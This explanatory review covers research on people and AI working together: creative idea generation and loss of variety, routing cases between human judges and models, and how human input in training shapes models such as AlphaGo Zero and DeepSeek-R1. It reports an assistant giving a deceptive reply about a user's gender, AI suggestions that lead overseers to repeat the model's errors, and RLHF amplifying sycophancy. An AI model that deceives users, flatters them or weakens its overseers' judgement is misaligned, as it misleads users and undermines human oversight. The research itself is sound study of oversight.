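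People would not get the full benefit of a stronger model. GPT-4o answering freely was 25 points more accurate than Llama, but people who used it were only 5 to 9 points more accurate than people who used Llama. If someone leaves out a necessary fact, a model with more knowledge may still be unable to answer. It could do better by noticing the gap and asking about it, which depends on training models to converse well, not just answer well.

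In the inventory game, a stronger model might spot the missing orders by itself, leaving players with less to add. Baek and colleagues accept that better models, or better ways of passing on human guidance, could narrow or reverse the advantage of leaving the final decision to a person. Players could still contribute information that never reaches the software, such as a phone call from a supplier.

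Greater accuracy alone would have changed little for the doctors, since GPT-4 was already far more accurate than they were on these cases. Goh and colleagues propose changing how the model interacts with doctors, for instance by having it point out findings that do not fit the doctor's diagnosis. That would help a doctor who has settled on the wrong answer too early, if the model has been given those findings.

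## Writing, brainstorming and product development with AI

A novelist can keep a model's plot and replace its ending, because a story has separable parts, whereas a doctor who disagrees with a model's diagnosis has to choose between the two. The novelist can also ask for five endings and use only the best, so a bad suggestion may waste little more than the time it takes to read. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than a typical one, but someone has to recognise it to get that benefit.

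These features may explain why the meta-analysis found better average results for creation tasks than for decisions. But open-ended work is harder to score, because a proposal can be original but unworkable, or the reverse, and its value may depend on what everyone else has proposed.

### Product proposals at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in Organization Science in June 2026, reports a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees each spent a day developing a proposal, such as a new product or package, for a real problem in their business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chat tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know the conditions of the experiment scored the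 proposals from 1 to 10.

| Who developed the proposal | Proposals | Average quality, in standard deviations | Share in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 (baseline) | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, using half the staff time. The evidence that AI helped pairs is weaker. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 higher than pairs without it and had more proposals in the top 10%, but neither difference was statistically significant. The largest difference in the table, 15.0% against 5.8%, is between pairs with AI and individuals without it, so it combines the effect of the AI with the effect of having a colleague.

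The experiment had no AI-only condition, so it can show augmentation but not synergy. This matters because the AI wrote more than three quarters of the sentences in many of the proposals. GPT-4 might have scored as well by itself, or much worse if the participants' prompts contained knowledge of the business that it lacked. The groups with AI also had an hour's training in how to use it, so the results measure the combined effect of the tool and the training.

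AI lengthened the proposals from about 380 words to nearly 900, so the experts may have been rewarding thoroughness. The researchers reply that longer proposals did not score higher among people without AI, but this only partly addresses the concern because those proposals were on average less than half as long. Their better evidence comes from an earlier stage, when participants produced five ideas before choosing one to develop. AI had already improved the average quality of those five ideas.

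AI did not help people choose their best idea. Pairs without AI picked it about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI, whether alone or in pairs. Random choice would succeed 20% of the time. If people who miss the best idea choose randomly among the other four, a drop from 50% to 37% lowers the expected quality of the chosen idea by about 0.19 standard deviations. AI improved the ideas enough to outweigh the poorer choices, but a company might do better still by generating ideas with AI and having colleagues choose among them without it. The researchers did not test why people with AI chose less well, but they suggest that the AI's approval may have made people less critical, or that people understood ideas less well when they had not developed them alone.

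### Searching for a hidden word

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) did include groups made up only of AI. In its guessing game, a player tries to find a hidden word and learns after each guess how close that guess is in meaning. After ten guesses, another player takes over and sees the best guess so far. A game lasts ten rounds, or 100 guesses. In some games every player was a person, in others every player was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in mixed games each round was randomly assigned to a person or the AI. People did not know that some guesses might come from an AI.

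For each round, the researchers took the best score reached so far, then averaged these scores over the game. Mixed groups averaged 87.8 and AI-only groups 65.3, with human-only groups in between. The mixed groups therefore achieved synergy, although each was a chain of players rather than one person working with one model.

Li, Marjieh and colleagues attribute the result to differences in how people and Gemini searched. Gemini almost always guessed words close to the hint, even when the hint had a low score. When the hidden word was "compass", its guesses clustered around subjects such as musical instruments. People stayed close to high-scoring hints but tried other subjects when the score was low. In 100 guesses, AI-only groups tried about 37 different words and mixed groups about 58. A person's guess could move the search to a better area, which Gemini then explored efficiently. Consistent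 with this, Gemini scored much higher in mixed groups than in AI-only ones, while people scored about the same with or without it.

The useful skill was changing direction when the current one wasn't working. Variety alone did not produce good scores. People who played all ten rounds alone tried the most words, about 86, but scored lower than groups of people. Making Gemini's guesses more random increased their variety without improving its results.

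Adding a second AI model gave some of the same benefit. Groups that mixed Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 72.8, higher than groups using either model alone but well below the groups that included people. The human advantage may also be easier to replace than that gap suggests. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a fast, inexpensive model from 2025, and its prompt asked only for a one-word guess. A stronger model with instructions to abandon poor hints might not get stuck.

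The scoring also rewards speed. Human-only groups caught up with the mixed groups by the last two rounds, so adding AI helped people find good words sooner but did not lead them to better words by the end.

### A human partner or a chatbot

Most experiments compare people using AI with people working without help. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University instead asked whether a chatbot is as good a partner as another person. In *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, they randomly assigned participants to 68 human pairs or to 72 pairs of one person and GPT-4o. The partners took turns thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick or a fork, and writing short stories.

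Two of the researchers, Clin Lai and Roger Beaty, describe the results in *Q&A*, a university interview by McAuliffe (2026). Pairs with AI produced about 12 uses per object, compared with 10 for human pairs. The AI's ideas were about 13 words long, compared with three for human ideas. The pairs with AI at first appeared more original, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length.

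The human pairs' ideas differed more from one another, and the difference grew as they kept working. People's own contributions were also more varied with a human partner, even after the researchers set aside what the partner had said. Beaty and Lai suggest that people may have been less engaged when working with the AI, but they did not measure engagement.

The finding that human pairs were more creative therefore rests mainly on the variety of their ideas and on what each person contributed. The experiment did not test people or the AI working alone, so it does not measure augmentation or synergy. Its results are compatible with those at Procter & Gamble, where experts judged the quality of one finished proposal. A person may write a better proposal with AI than alone and still explore fewer ideas than two colleagues would.

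PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* describes an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Judges rated ideas from pairs of people as more original than ideas from people using ChatGPT or Google, with no meaningful difference between the ChatGPT and Google groups.

The way people work with a model can change the result. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How human-AI interaction becomes more creative* reports that joint creativity did not increase over repeated sessions unless people had guidance on developing ideas together with the AI. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, found that a chatbot that prompted people to reflect and let them lead improved ideas while preserving their variety and people's sense of ownership.

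### Better answers that resemble each other

A model can improve each user's work while making users' work more alike. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, asked people for hypotheses about why the stars might be disappearing one by one. One person suggested that the world is an illusion and its artist is erasing them, another that a huge cloud is blocking the view, and a third that aliens are draining their energy. Three answers from an AI model all involved dark matter or something like it. Any one of the model's answers might impress a reader, but 50 such answers would contain few distinct ideas.

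Earlier studies found the same pattern. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) recounts Doshi and Hauser's finding that stories written with AI help were rated more creative but were more similar to each other. Moon and colleagues found that each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as each GPT-4 essay. At Procter & Gamble, proposals written with AI were more alike in content, even though AI did not narrow their range of quality. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. AI removed that difference, which broadened each person's thinking but eliminated one source of variety between them.

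Nguyen and colleagues measure variety as the average difference in meaning between two pieces of work picked at random. If a share x of people use the AI,

variety = (1 − x)² × D₁ + x² × D₂ + 2x(1 − x) × D₃

Suppose the average difference is 0.50 between two pieces made without AI (D₁), 0.20 between two made with it (D₂), and 0.45 between one of each (D₃). Variety falls from 0.50 to 0.40 when half the population uses the AI, and to 0.20 when everyone does. The second half of users causes twice the loss of the first, because pairs of AI-assisted pieces become much more common. Average quality rises in a straight line as more people use the AI. The gain in quality would therefore be easier to detect in a small pilot than the loss of variety.

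Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens when people can choose whether to use AI help. They offered each of three forms of help from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to a separate group of 50 people generating hypotheses. The table compares each whole group, including those who declined the help, with people who worked without AI.

| Help on offer | Share who used it | Variety | Quality | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
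| A finished answer to copy | 50% | −16% | +24% | −40% |
| A draft to edit | 53% | −6% | +3% | −21% |
| Ideas to write up | 67% | +5% | −5% | −12% |

The groups were small, so the differences of a few per cent could be due to chance. But the pattern matches the researchers' larger experiments, which used other models and also covered short stories. Copying the AI improved quality and saved time the most, but it also reduced variety the most. Variety was generally higher when people wrote the final version themselves.

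### Where a person can restore variety

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested which part of story writing to leave to a person. The study divided the work into a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision, with a different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo at each stage. Independent readers rated the all-AI stories as more creative than the all-human ones (5.10 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale), but the all-AI stories were far less varied (0.19 against 0.53).

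The researchers then gave one role to people and left the others to the AI. When people reviewed the text, variety in the final stories barely changed, to 0.21, because the AI could ignore their comments. Variety reached 0.28 when people wrote the draft, 0.36 when they wrote the plan and 0.40 when they made the revisions. Human drafts were at first about as varied as the drafts the AI wrote from human plans, but the AI's later revisions removed more of their variety. A plan determines the events of a story, and the AI mostly kept those events while rewording and elaborating them.

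Li, Hu and colleagues recommend human planning because it added variety while keeping creativity at the AI's level. The evidence that creativity stayed at that level is limited, because with about 24 stories in each condition, creativity after human planning did not differ significantly from either the all-AI or the all-human level. The result for reviewers is more troubling, since many workplaces have AI produce the work and a person comment on it.

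Developers could also try to make the AI more varied. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced a single model with a mixture of five models and many assigned personas, variety increased in most settings. But *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that spreading users across AI providers does not restore what is lost. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the personas separately from the mixture of models, so the personas may account for the difference.

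### Judging a design by one user's output

A developer who tested only individual users would choose the design that gives people a finished answer to copy, since it produced the best work in the least time. Users would have good reason to agree, because each one gets the full benefit of a better answer, while the loss of variety affects the people who read, fund or choose among everyone's work. Asking users what they want, as human-centred design requires, would not reveal this loss unless the developer also asked those other people.

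The loss of variety matters little for fire extinguisher instructions, but it matters when a company asks ten teams for proposals and launches only the best. If the proposals' eventual values are independent and normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If AI makes the proposals so similar that their values have a correlation of 0.5, the best is on average only 1.09 above it. The mean would have to rise by 0.45 standard deviations to compensate, which is more than the 0.37 that people working alone gained from AI at Procter & Gamble. The correlation is invented, and proposals with similar wording need not succeed or fail together, but the calculation shows how every team could improve while the company's best option got worse.

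To detect such a loss, a developer has to give many people the same task, with different levels of AI use, and compare their work as a collection. An evaluation that scores each user separately cannot detect the loss, even if it tests the person alone, the AI alone and both together.

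## Deciding which cases go to a person

A company can collect ideas from both people and models and keep the best, but a yes-or-no question needs a single answer. When people see a model's answer and choose whether to accept it, they often choose badly. Routing removes that choice by using a rule to send each case to either the person or the model, and whichever receives it decides.

Much recent research on routing concerns people who judge AI output, for instance by deciding whether a sentence written by a model is true or whether an AI assistant is deceiving its user. According to the oversight argument for complementarity, people will increasingly need help with this work.

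### How a router works

Suppose a company wants to check facts in model-written text. A second model judges each sentence true or false. Software estimates this model's confidence, either by asking it for a percentage or by having it answer many times and counting how often it gives the same answer. The software corrects the estimate using cases with known answers. If answers with 90% confidence have been right only 75% of the time, it lowers 90% to 75%. The software then compares the corrected estimate with a person's expected accuracy and assigns the sentence to the model or the person, whichever is more likely to be right.

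The simplest rule is a threshold, which sends people every case on which the model's confidence is below, say, 62%. It takes no account of which cases people find hard. Learning to defer, for which Shi and colleagues cite work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, also estimates the person's chance of being right on each kind of case. In its simplest form, the rule sends case x to the person when

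h(x) − a(x) > c

Here h(x) is the chance that the person would judge the case correctly, a(x) is the chance that the AI would, and c is the smallest gain in accuracy that would justify the person's time. If time is free, c is zero and the rule maximises

accuracy = AI's accuracy + AI errors corrected − right AI answers discarded

with each term a share of all cases. In the earlier example of 100 questions, a rule that sent the person 12 of the 15 that only the person got right, and 5 of the 20 that only the AI got right, would score 70 + 12 − 5 = 77.

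To learn a rule for which cases go to a person, developers need past cases that record the person's answer, the AI's answer and the right answer. Most methods treat the person's accuracy as fixed, although it can change with practice and the help the person gets.

### A threshold for fact-checking

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a confidence threshold on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the most common verdict. An average of five or six online workers also checked each sentence, and the researchers took the majority view.

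The AI was correct on 87.7% of the sentences and the workers' majority answer on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, which is synergy. The gain was modest because people's 10.8-point advantage applied to only 15% of the sentences. It may also be slightly overstated because the researchers picked one of the best-performing thresholds on these same sentences, although a range of other thresholds also produced gains.

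Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about, even though it was less accurate than they were. They divided workers into ten groups, one without help and nine that saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Only the group that saw search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, did significantly better than people without help. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this group scored 79.3%, against 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, the group scored 64.0%, against 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

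Workers who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored as high as 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. Quotations probably worked better because people could use them as evidence for either answer.

With quotations and a majority vote, the routed system reached 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because the votes came from a later round that was open to people who had already done the task. By the final round, individual workers without help scored 82.7% on all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start, and routing without help reached 90.3%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made workers less accurate. A company would therefore have to keep measuring its staff's accuracy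 and adjusting the routing rule and the help it gives them.

### Automation, assistance or assignment

A designer can assign a case to the AI, to a person, or to a person who also sees the AI's prediction. There are too many possible combinations of these options to test each one. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky choose among them by measuring how accurate people are after seeing each possible level of AI confidence. In the radiology experiment, which Agarwal and Moehring also worked on, it was usually best for either the radiologist or the AI to decide alone.

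Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true. An AI that decides alone picks the likelier answer, so its chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the chance that a person who sees x decides correctly. The AI should decide alone when

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

Automation improves accuracy here only because people give the AI's good predictions too little weight. If they used the AI's probability ideally, automation would never improve accuracy.

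The shape of V also determines whether people should see the exact probability. Suppose the AI gives half of the uncertain statements a 40% chance of being true and the other half 60%. If people see those figures, their accuracy is the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6). If they learn only that the average chance is 50%, their accuracy is V(0.5). When V is bowl-shaped, accuracy is higher with the exact figures, so people should see them.

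In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They saw probabilities from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, but could search the web themselves. When the AI's probability was an uninformative 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was 81%, they were right only about 79% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues calculated from these results that the AI should decide alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and that people should see its probability and decide the rest. They then tested this policy and several others on new participants.

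| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without AI help | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its help | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people seeing its probability | 74.9% |

Routing beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, but showing people the AI's probability as well added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. A probability close to 50% contains little useful information. If a law required people to decide every case, however, showing them the probability would add about 3.5 points. Routing also cut the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to 20, counting the automated statements as zero.

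The results for each policy were within two percentage points of the predictions, which is good evidence for the method. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on which cases the designer sends them or which model produced the probability. That is less plausible when people and the AI rely on the same evidence, as in radiology, than in this experiment, where their judgements were only weakly correlated.

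Agarwal and colleagues also studied why people gave the AI too little weight. They estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. Telling people how accurate the AI is may therefore do little for those who mainly overestimate their own information. For the radiologists, by contrast, the problem was distrust of the AI.

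In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimated what would happen with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. Sol scored 86.4% alone. The best policy would raise this only to 86.7%, and people would have to judge 139 of every 1,000 statements to gain three or four right answers. If people decided every case after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked were due to incorrect or ambiguous labels in the dataset.

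### When confidence does not identify the errors

A confidence threshold can fail even when the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose an AI is right on 70 of 100 questions and reports 70% confidence on every one. A threshold can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same confidence. A second AI is also right on 70, but accurately reports 90% confidence on 60 questions and 40% on the other 40. If people are right 65% of the time on each group, sending them the 40 low-confidence questions raises the number of correct answers to 54 + 26 = 80.

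Researchers use a statistic called AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The first AI has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and the second has 0.79. Correcting the confidence percentages usually doesn't improve AUROC, because it leaves the questions ranked in much the same order of confidence.

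Even good separation isn't enough if people find the same questions hard. Suppose people still get 65 of the 100 right, but with 85% accuracy on the questions where the second AI is confident and 35% on the others. Sending them the uncertain questions then lowers the score to 54 + 14 = 68, because people do even worse on those questions than the AI does, although the router correctly identified them as the ones the AI was likely to get wrong.

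Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with the majority answers of online workers on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. On 952 test questions, the AI scored 68.9% and the workers 49.9%. The best combination scored 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The researchers estimated that a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting such a small effect.

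People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could have raised accuracy by no more than 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone. The routing rules left between 93% and 99% of the questions with the AI. On 122 of the questions where the AI was least confident, people still did worse than the AI, scoring 28.4% against 37.7%. People had more to contribute on some of the deception tasks. For example, they were good at noticing social manipulation, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats. But the AI's confidence on the deception tasks had an AUROC of about 0.5, so it was no help in deciding which cases to send to a person.

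### A large opportunity that routers mostly missed

Shi and colleagues reduced the problem of a dominant AI by choosing safety-related questions that both people and models often get wrong. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction as unsafe. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3%. An oracle would have reached 78.0%, so there was much more to gain than in the study by Xu and colleagues.

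Routing achieved little of the potential gain. The researchers tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. For each combination, they used the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which favours routing. Even so, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better partner alone.

Some results were better than that average. The simplest rule follows whichever side is more consistent. When the researchers pooled all the test questions and paired Sonnet with people who had no help, this rule raised accuracy from 67.0% to 67.9%. The gain was statistically significant, but an oracle would have scored 79.1% on the same questions.

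The models' stated confidence was somewhat informative, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 0.64 for agreement among the three people. However, many of the errors that people could have corrected were ones the model made consistently. On one group of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. The consistency-based rule missed 39 of the human corrections on unsafe tasks because Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time.

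Other rules sent almost every question to only one of the two, the person or the AI. A threshold fitted to Gemini's confidence sent people only 54 of 3,163 test questions and captured 15 of the 418 available corrections. Rules that used people more often captured more corrections but also discarded more of the AI's correct answers.

The researchers also tried routing by subject. They turned the patterns Xu and colleagues had found into written instructions and had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, decide who should answer each question. On average, this was no better than letting the AI answer everything. Patterns from one collection of tasks may not apply to another, so a company would need to test its routing rule on its own cases.

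### Help that leads people to repeat the AI's errors

Shi and colleagues also tested whether AI help made people more useful partners. In one version, people saw up to three answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason but no indication of which the model ranked first. People's overall accuracy hardly changed, but they got different questions right.

| People's accuracy | Without help | With Sonnet's suggestions |
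|---|---|---|
| Questions Sonnet got right (65.3%) | 76% | 84% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong (34.7%) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |

The gain on the larger group of questions almost cancelled out the loss on the smaller one, so an evaluation that measured only people's average accuracy would have missed most of the harm to routing. A router benefits from people's right answers only where the AI is wrong. The share of all questions on which people could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, which lowers the oracle's score from 78.0% to about 72.4%.

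In one case, an AI assistant gave a user an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant replied that it had no information about it. All three people who worked without help recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included the correct answer but also arguments that the reply was truthful, and two of the three people who saw them chose the wrong answer. More generally, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people rarely chose the right one. On the deception questions, which included this case, they did so in only 11% of the responses that picked a suggestion.

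The second kind of help split each question into smaller ones. Gemini answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. The smaller questions can also miss the purpose of the original. When Xu and colleagues tried this on conversations that might involve deception, the model produced smaller questions about the subject, such as gardening, and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

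The comparison between people with and without help is observational. Shi and colleagues collected the judgements in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. The AI helpers also couldn't search the web, although the models they were compared with could on two of the question sets. This may explain part of the harm on factual questions, where accuracy on one set fell by 26 points with Sonnet's suggestions.

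Other evidence is mixed. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers and found a large improvement where the AI was right and no significant change where it was wrong. But in the fact-checking experiment, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict became worse at catching its errors. That experiment tested its different versions at the same time on separate groups, so it is better evidence that the AI's help caused the change.

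Routing doesn't undo this harm. Shi and colleagues found that on questions the AI got wrong, Sonnet's suggestions still lowered the routed system's accuracy by 7.2 points. The loss with Gemini's smaller questions was 1.7 points and could have been due to chance. On questions the AI got right, routing removed most of the benefit of help, because the router was already using the AI's answer for many of them.

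Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence instead of a verdict, or asking for their judgement before they see any advice. They want researchers to test these methods on errors that the AI makes with high confidence. A router based on confidence may never send those errors to a person. A company could look for them by having people judge a small random sample of the cases where the AI is confident, without seeing its answers.

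## When human input limits what a model learns

People can make a finished model's results worse by overriding it, and their input during training can also lower its final performance.

| Human input | Example | How it can lower final performance |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge built in by hand | Programmers give a chess program rules for judging positions | The program cannot consider what the rules leave out |
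| Examples to imitate | A model learns to reproduce people's worked solutions | Training rewards resemblance to people, even where a better method exists |
| Judgements used as reward | People compare answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | The model also learns whatever the judges like by mistake |

Developers of chat models rely mainly on examples and judgements. They first train a model to predict text, most of it written by people, and then to imitate good answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the high-reward ones more likely.

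### Knowledge built in by hand

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from general methods, chiefly search and learning, that improve as computing power becomes cheaper. In the 1970s, for example, speech recognition systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more calculation.

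Sutton argues that building human knowledge into a system hinders progress for two reasons. It makes the system more complicated and so less able to benefit from extra computing power, and it takes up time that researchers could spend on general methods.

Sutton's essay is an interpretation of chosen historical cases rather than a measurement. He acknowledges that modern image recognition networks still use a few built-in assumptions about how pictures work. His argument is about knowledge that researchers write in by hand, which differs from what a model learns from human examples. A language model, for instance, learns grammar from human writing without anyone programming it in.

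### Go without human games

DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, learned first from human experts' games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. Before each move, the program uses these estimates to search possible continuations, and it usually finds better moves than the network first suggested. Training then adjusts the network to suggest the moves the search found and to predict the eventual winner. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

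After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. That result is weak evidence about the effect of training on human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design were worth about 600 Elo points each. A player with a 1,200-point advantage is expected to win 99.9% of games.

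They also trained a network of the new design to predict strong players' moves. It played better than the self-taught program at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours. This shows that self-play is better than imitation alone, but not that starting with human games harms a program that then practises against itself.

AlphaGo Master used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and had hand-designed features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89 games to 11. The result suggests that human input held Master back, though it cannot separate the effect of the games from that of the features. A difference in the amount of training may also have contributed.

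AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to choose previously unknown variations over them. It was slow to learn the ladder, a capturing sequence that human beginners learn early. Human knowledge can therefore save time even when it isn't needed for the best final result.

Silver and colleagues still gave the program the rules, a scoring method, and a network suited to the grid and symmetry of the board. The rules were the most important, because they let the program play millions of games and determine with certainty who had won each one.

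### A reasoning model without worked solutions

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek tried a similar approach with a language model. Their model, R1-Zero, started from a base model trained on a vast amount of human writing from web pages and books, but they skipped the usual step of training it to imitate worked solutions.

R1-Zero attempted each question 16 times, and software rewarded correct final answers in the required format. Training then favoured the attempts that did better than the group:

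advantage = (reward for this attempt − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the four right attempts, whatever that reasoning looked like.

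During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words that suggest checking or reconsidering, such as "wait" and "verify", became five to seven times as common in its reasoning. Guo and colleagues had left human-written solutions out of the training because they suspected that human reasoning might limit what a model explores. They point out that such solutions often omit the writer's checks, so a model that imitates them may not learn to check its own work.

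R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a second model, R1, from the same base. They had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's correct solutions in a natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. R1 first learned to imitate these examples, in which the human contribution was mainly style because the methods came from R1-Zero. The team then trained R1 with reinforcement learning, then on a much larger set of examples, and finally with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

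| Test (% correct) | R1-Zero | R1 after rewritten examples | R1 after first reinforcement learning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Programming | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

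R1-Zero outscored the finished R1 on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions, but R1 was far better at programming and following instructions. Their AIME scores differ by less than one question out of 30.

The second column shows R1 before any reinforcement learning, so its low mathematics scores don't show that the human examples did harm. The third column is a fairer comparison. There, R1 still trailed R1-Zero on mathematics and science, which fits the idea that human patterns limit exploration. But R1 had also been rewarded for keeping to one language, and the length of training differed, so the scores cannot isolate the effect of the examples.

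Guo and colleagues isolated the effect of the language reward using a smaller model. With the reward, the model kept to one language, its mathematics scores stayed about the same, and its programming scores fell slightly. This small loss is worth accepting where people have to check the reasoning, because they can't find mistakes in text they can't read.

### Rewarding agreement

Software cannot mark advice or an essay the way it can mark a mathematics answer. For such tasks, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then use its predictions as the reward.

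One known side effect is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes it worse. In the simplest case, all answers that agree with the user's mistake earn one reward and all answers that correct it earn another. Their analysis then gives

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × [p / (1 − p)]^β

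where p is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the agreeing answer, and β is how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before training, and raters prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons. After training, it will agree 27% of the time with a β of 1 and 65% of the time with a β of 5. If raters instead prefer the correction in 60% of comparisons, a β of 5 cuts agreement to 3%. With a high β, training can therefore turn a mild preference among raters into a large change in the model's behaviour, in either direction.

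Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared misconceptions matter most when the person who asked the question also rates the answers.

They then measured how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Generating more answers and keeping the one with the highest reward made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

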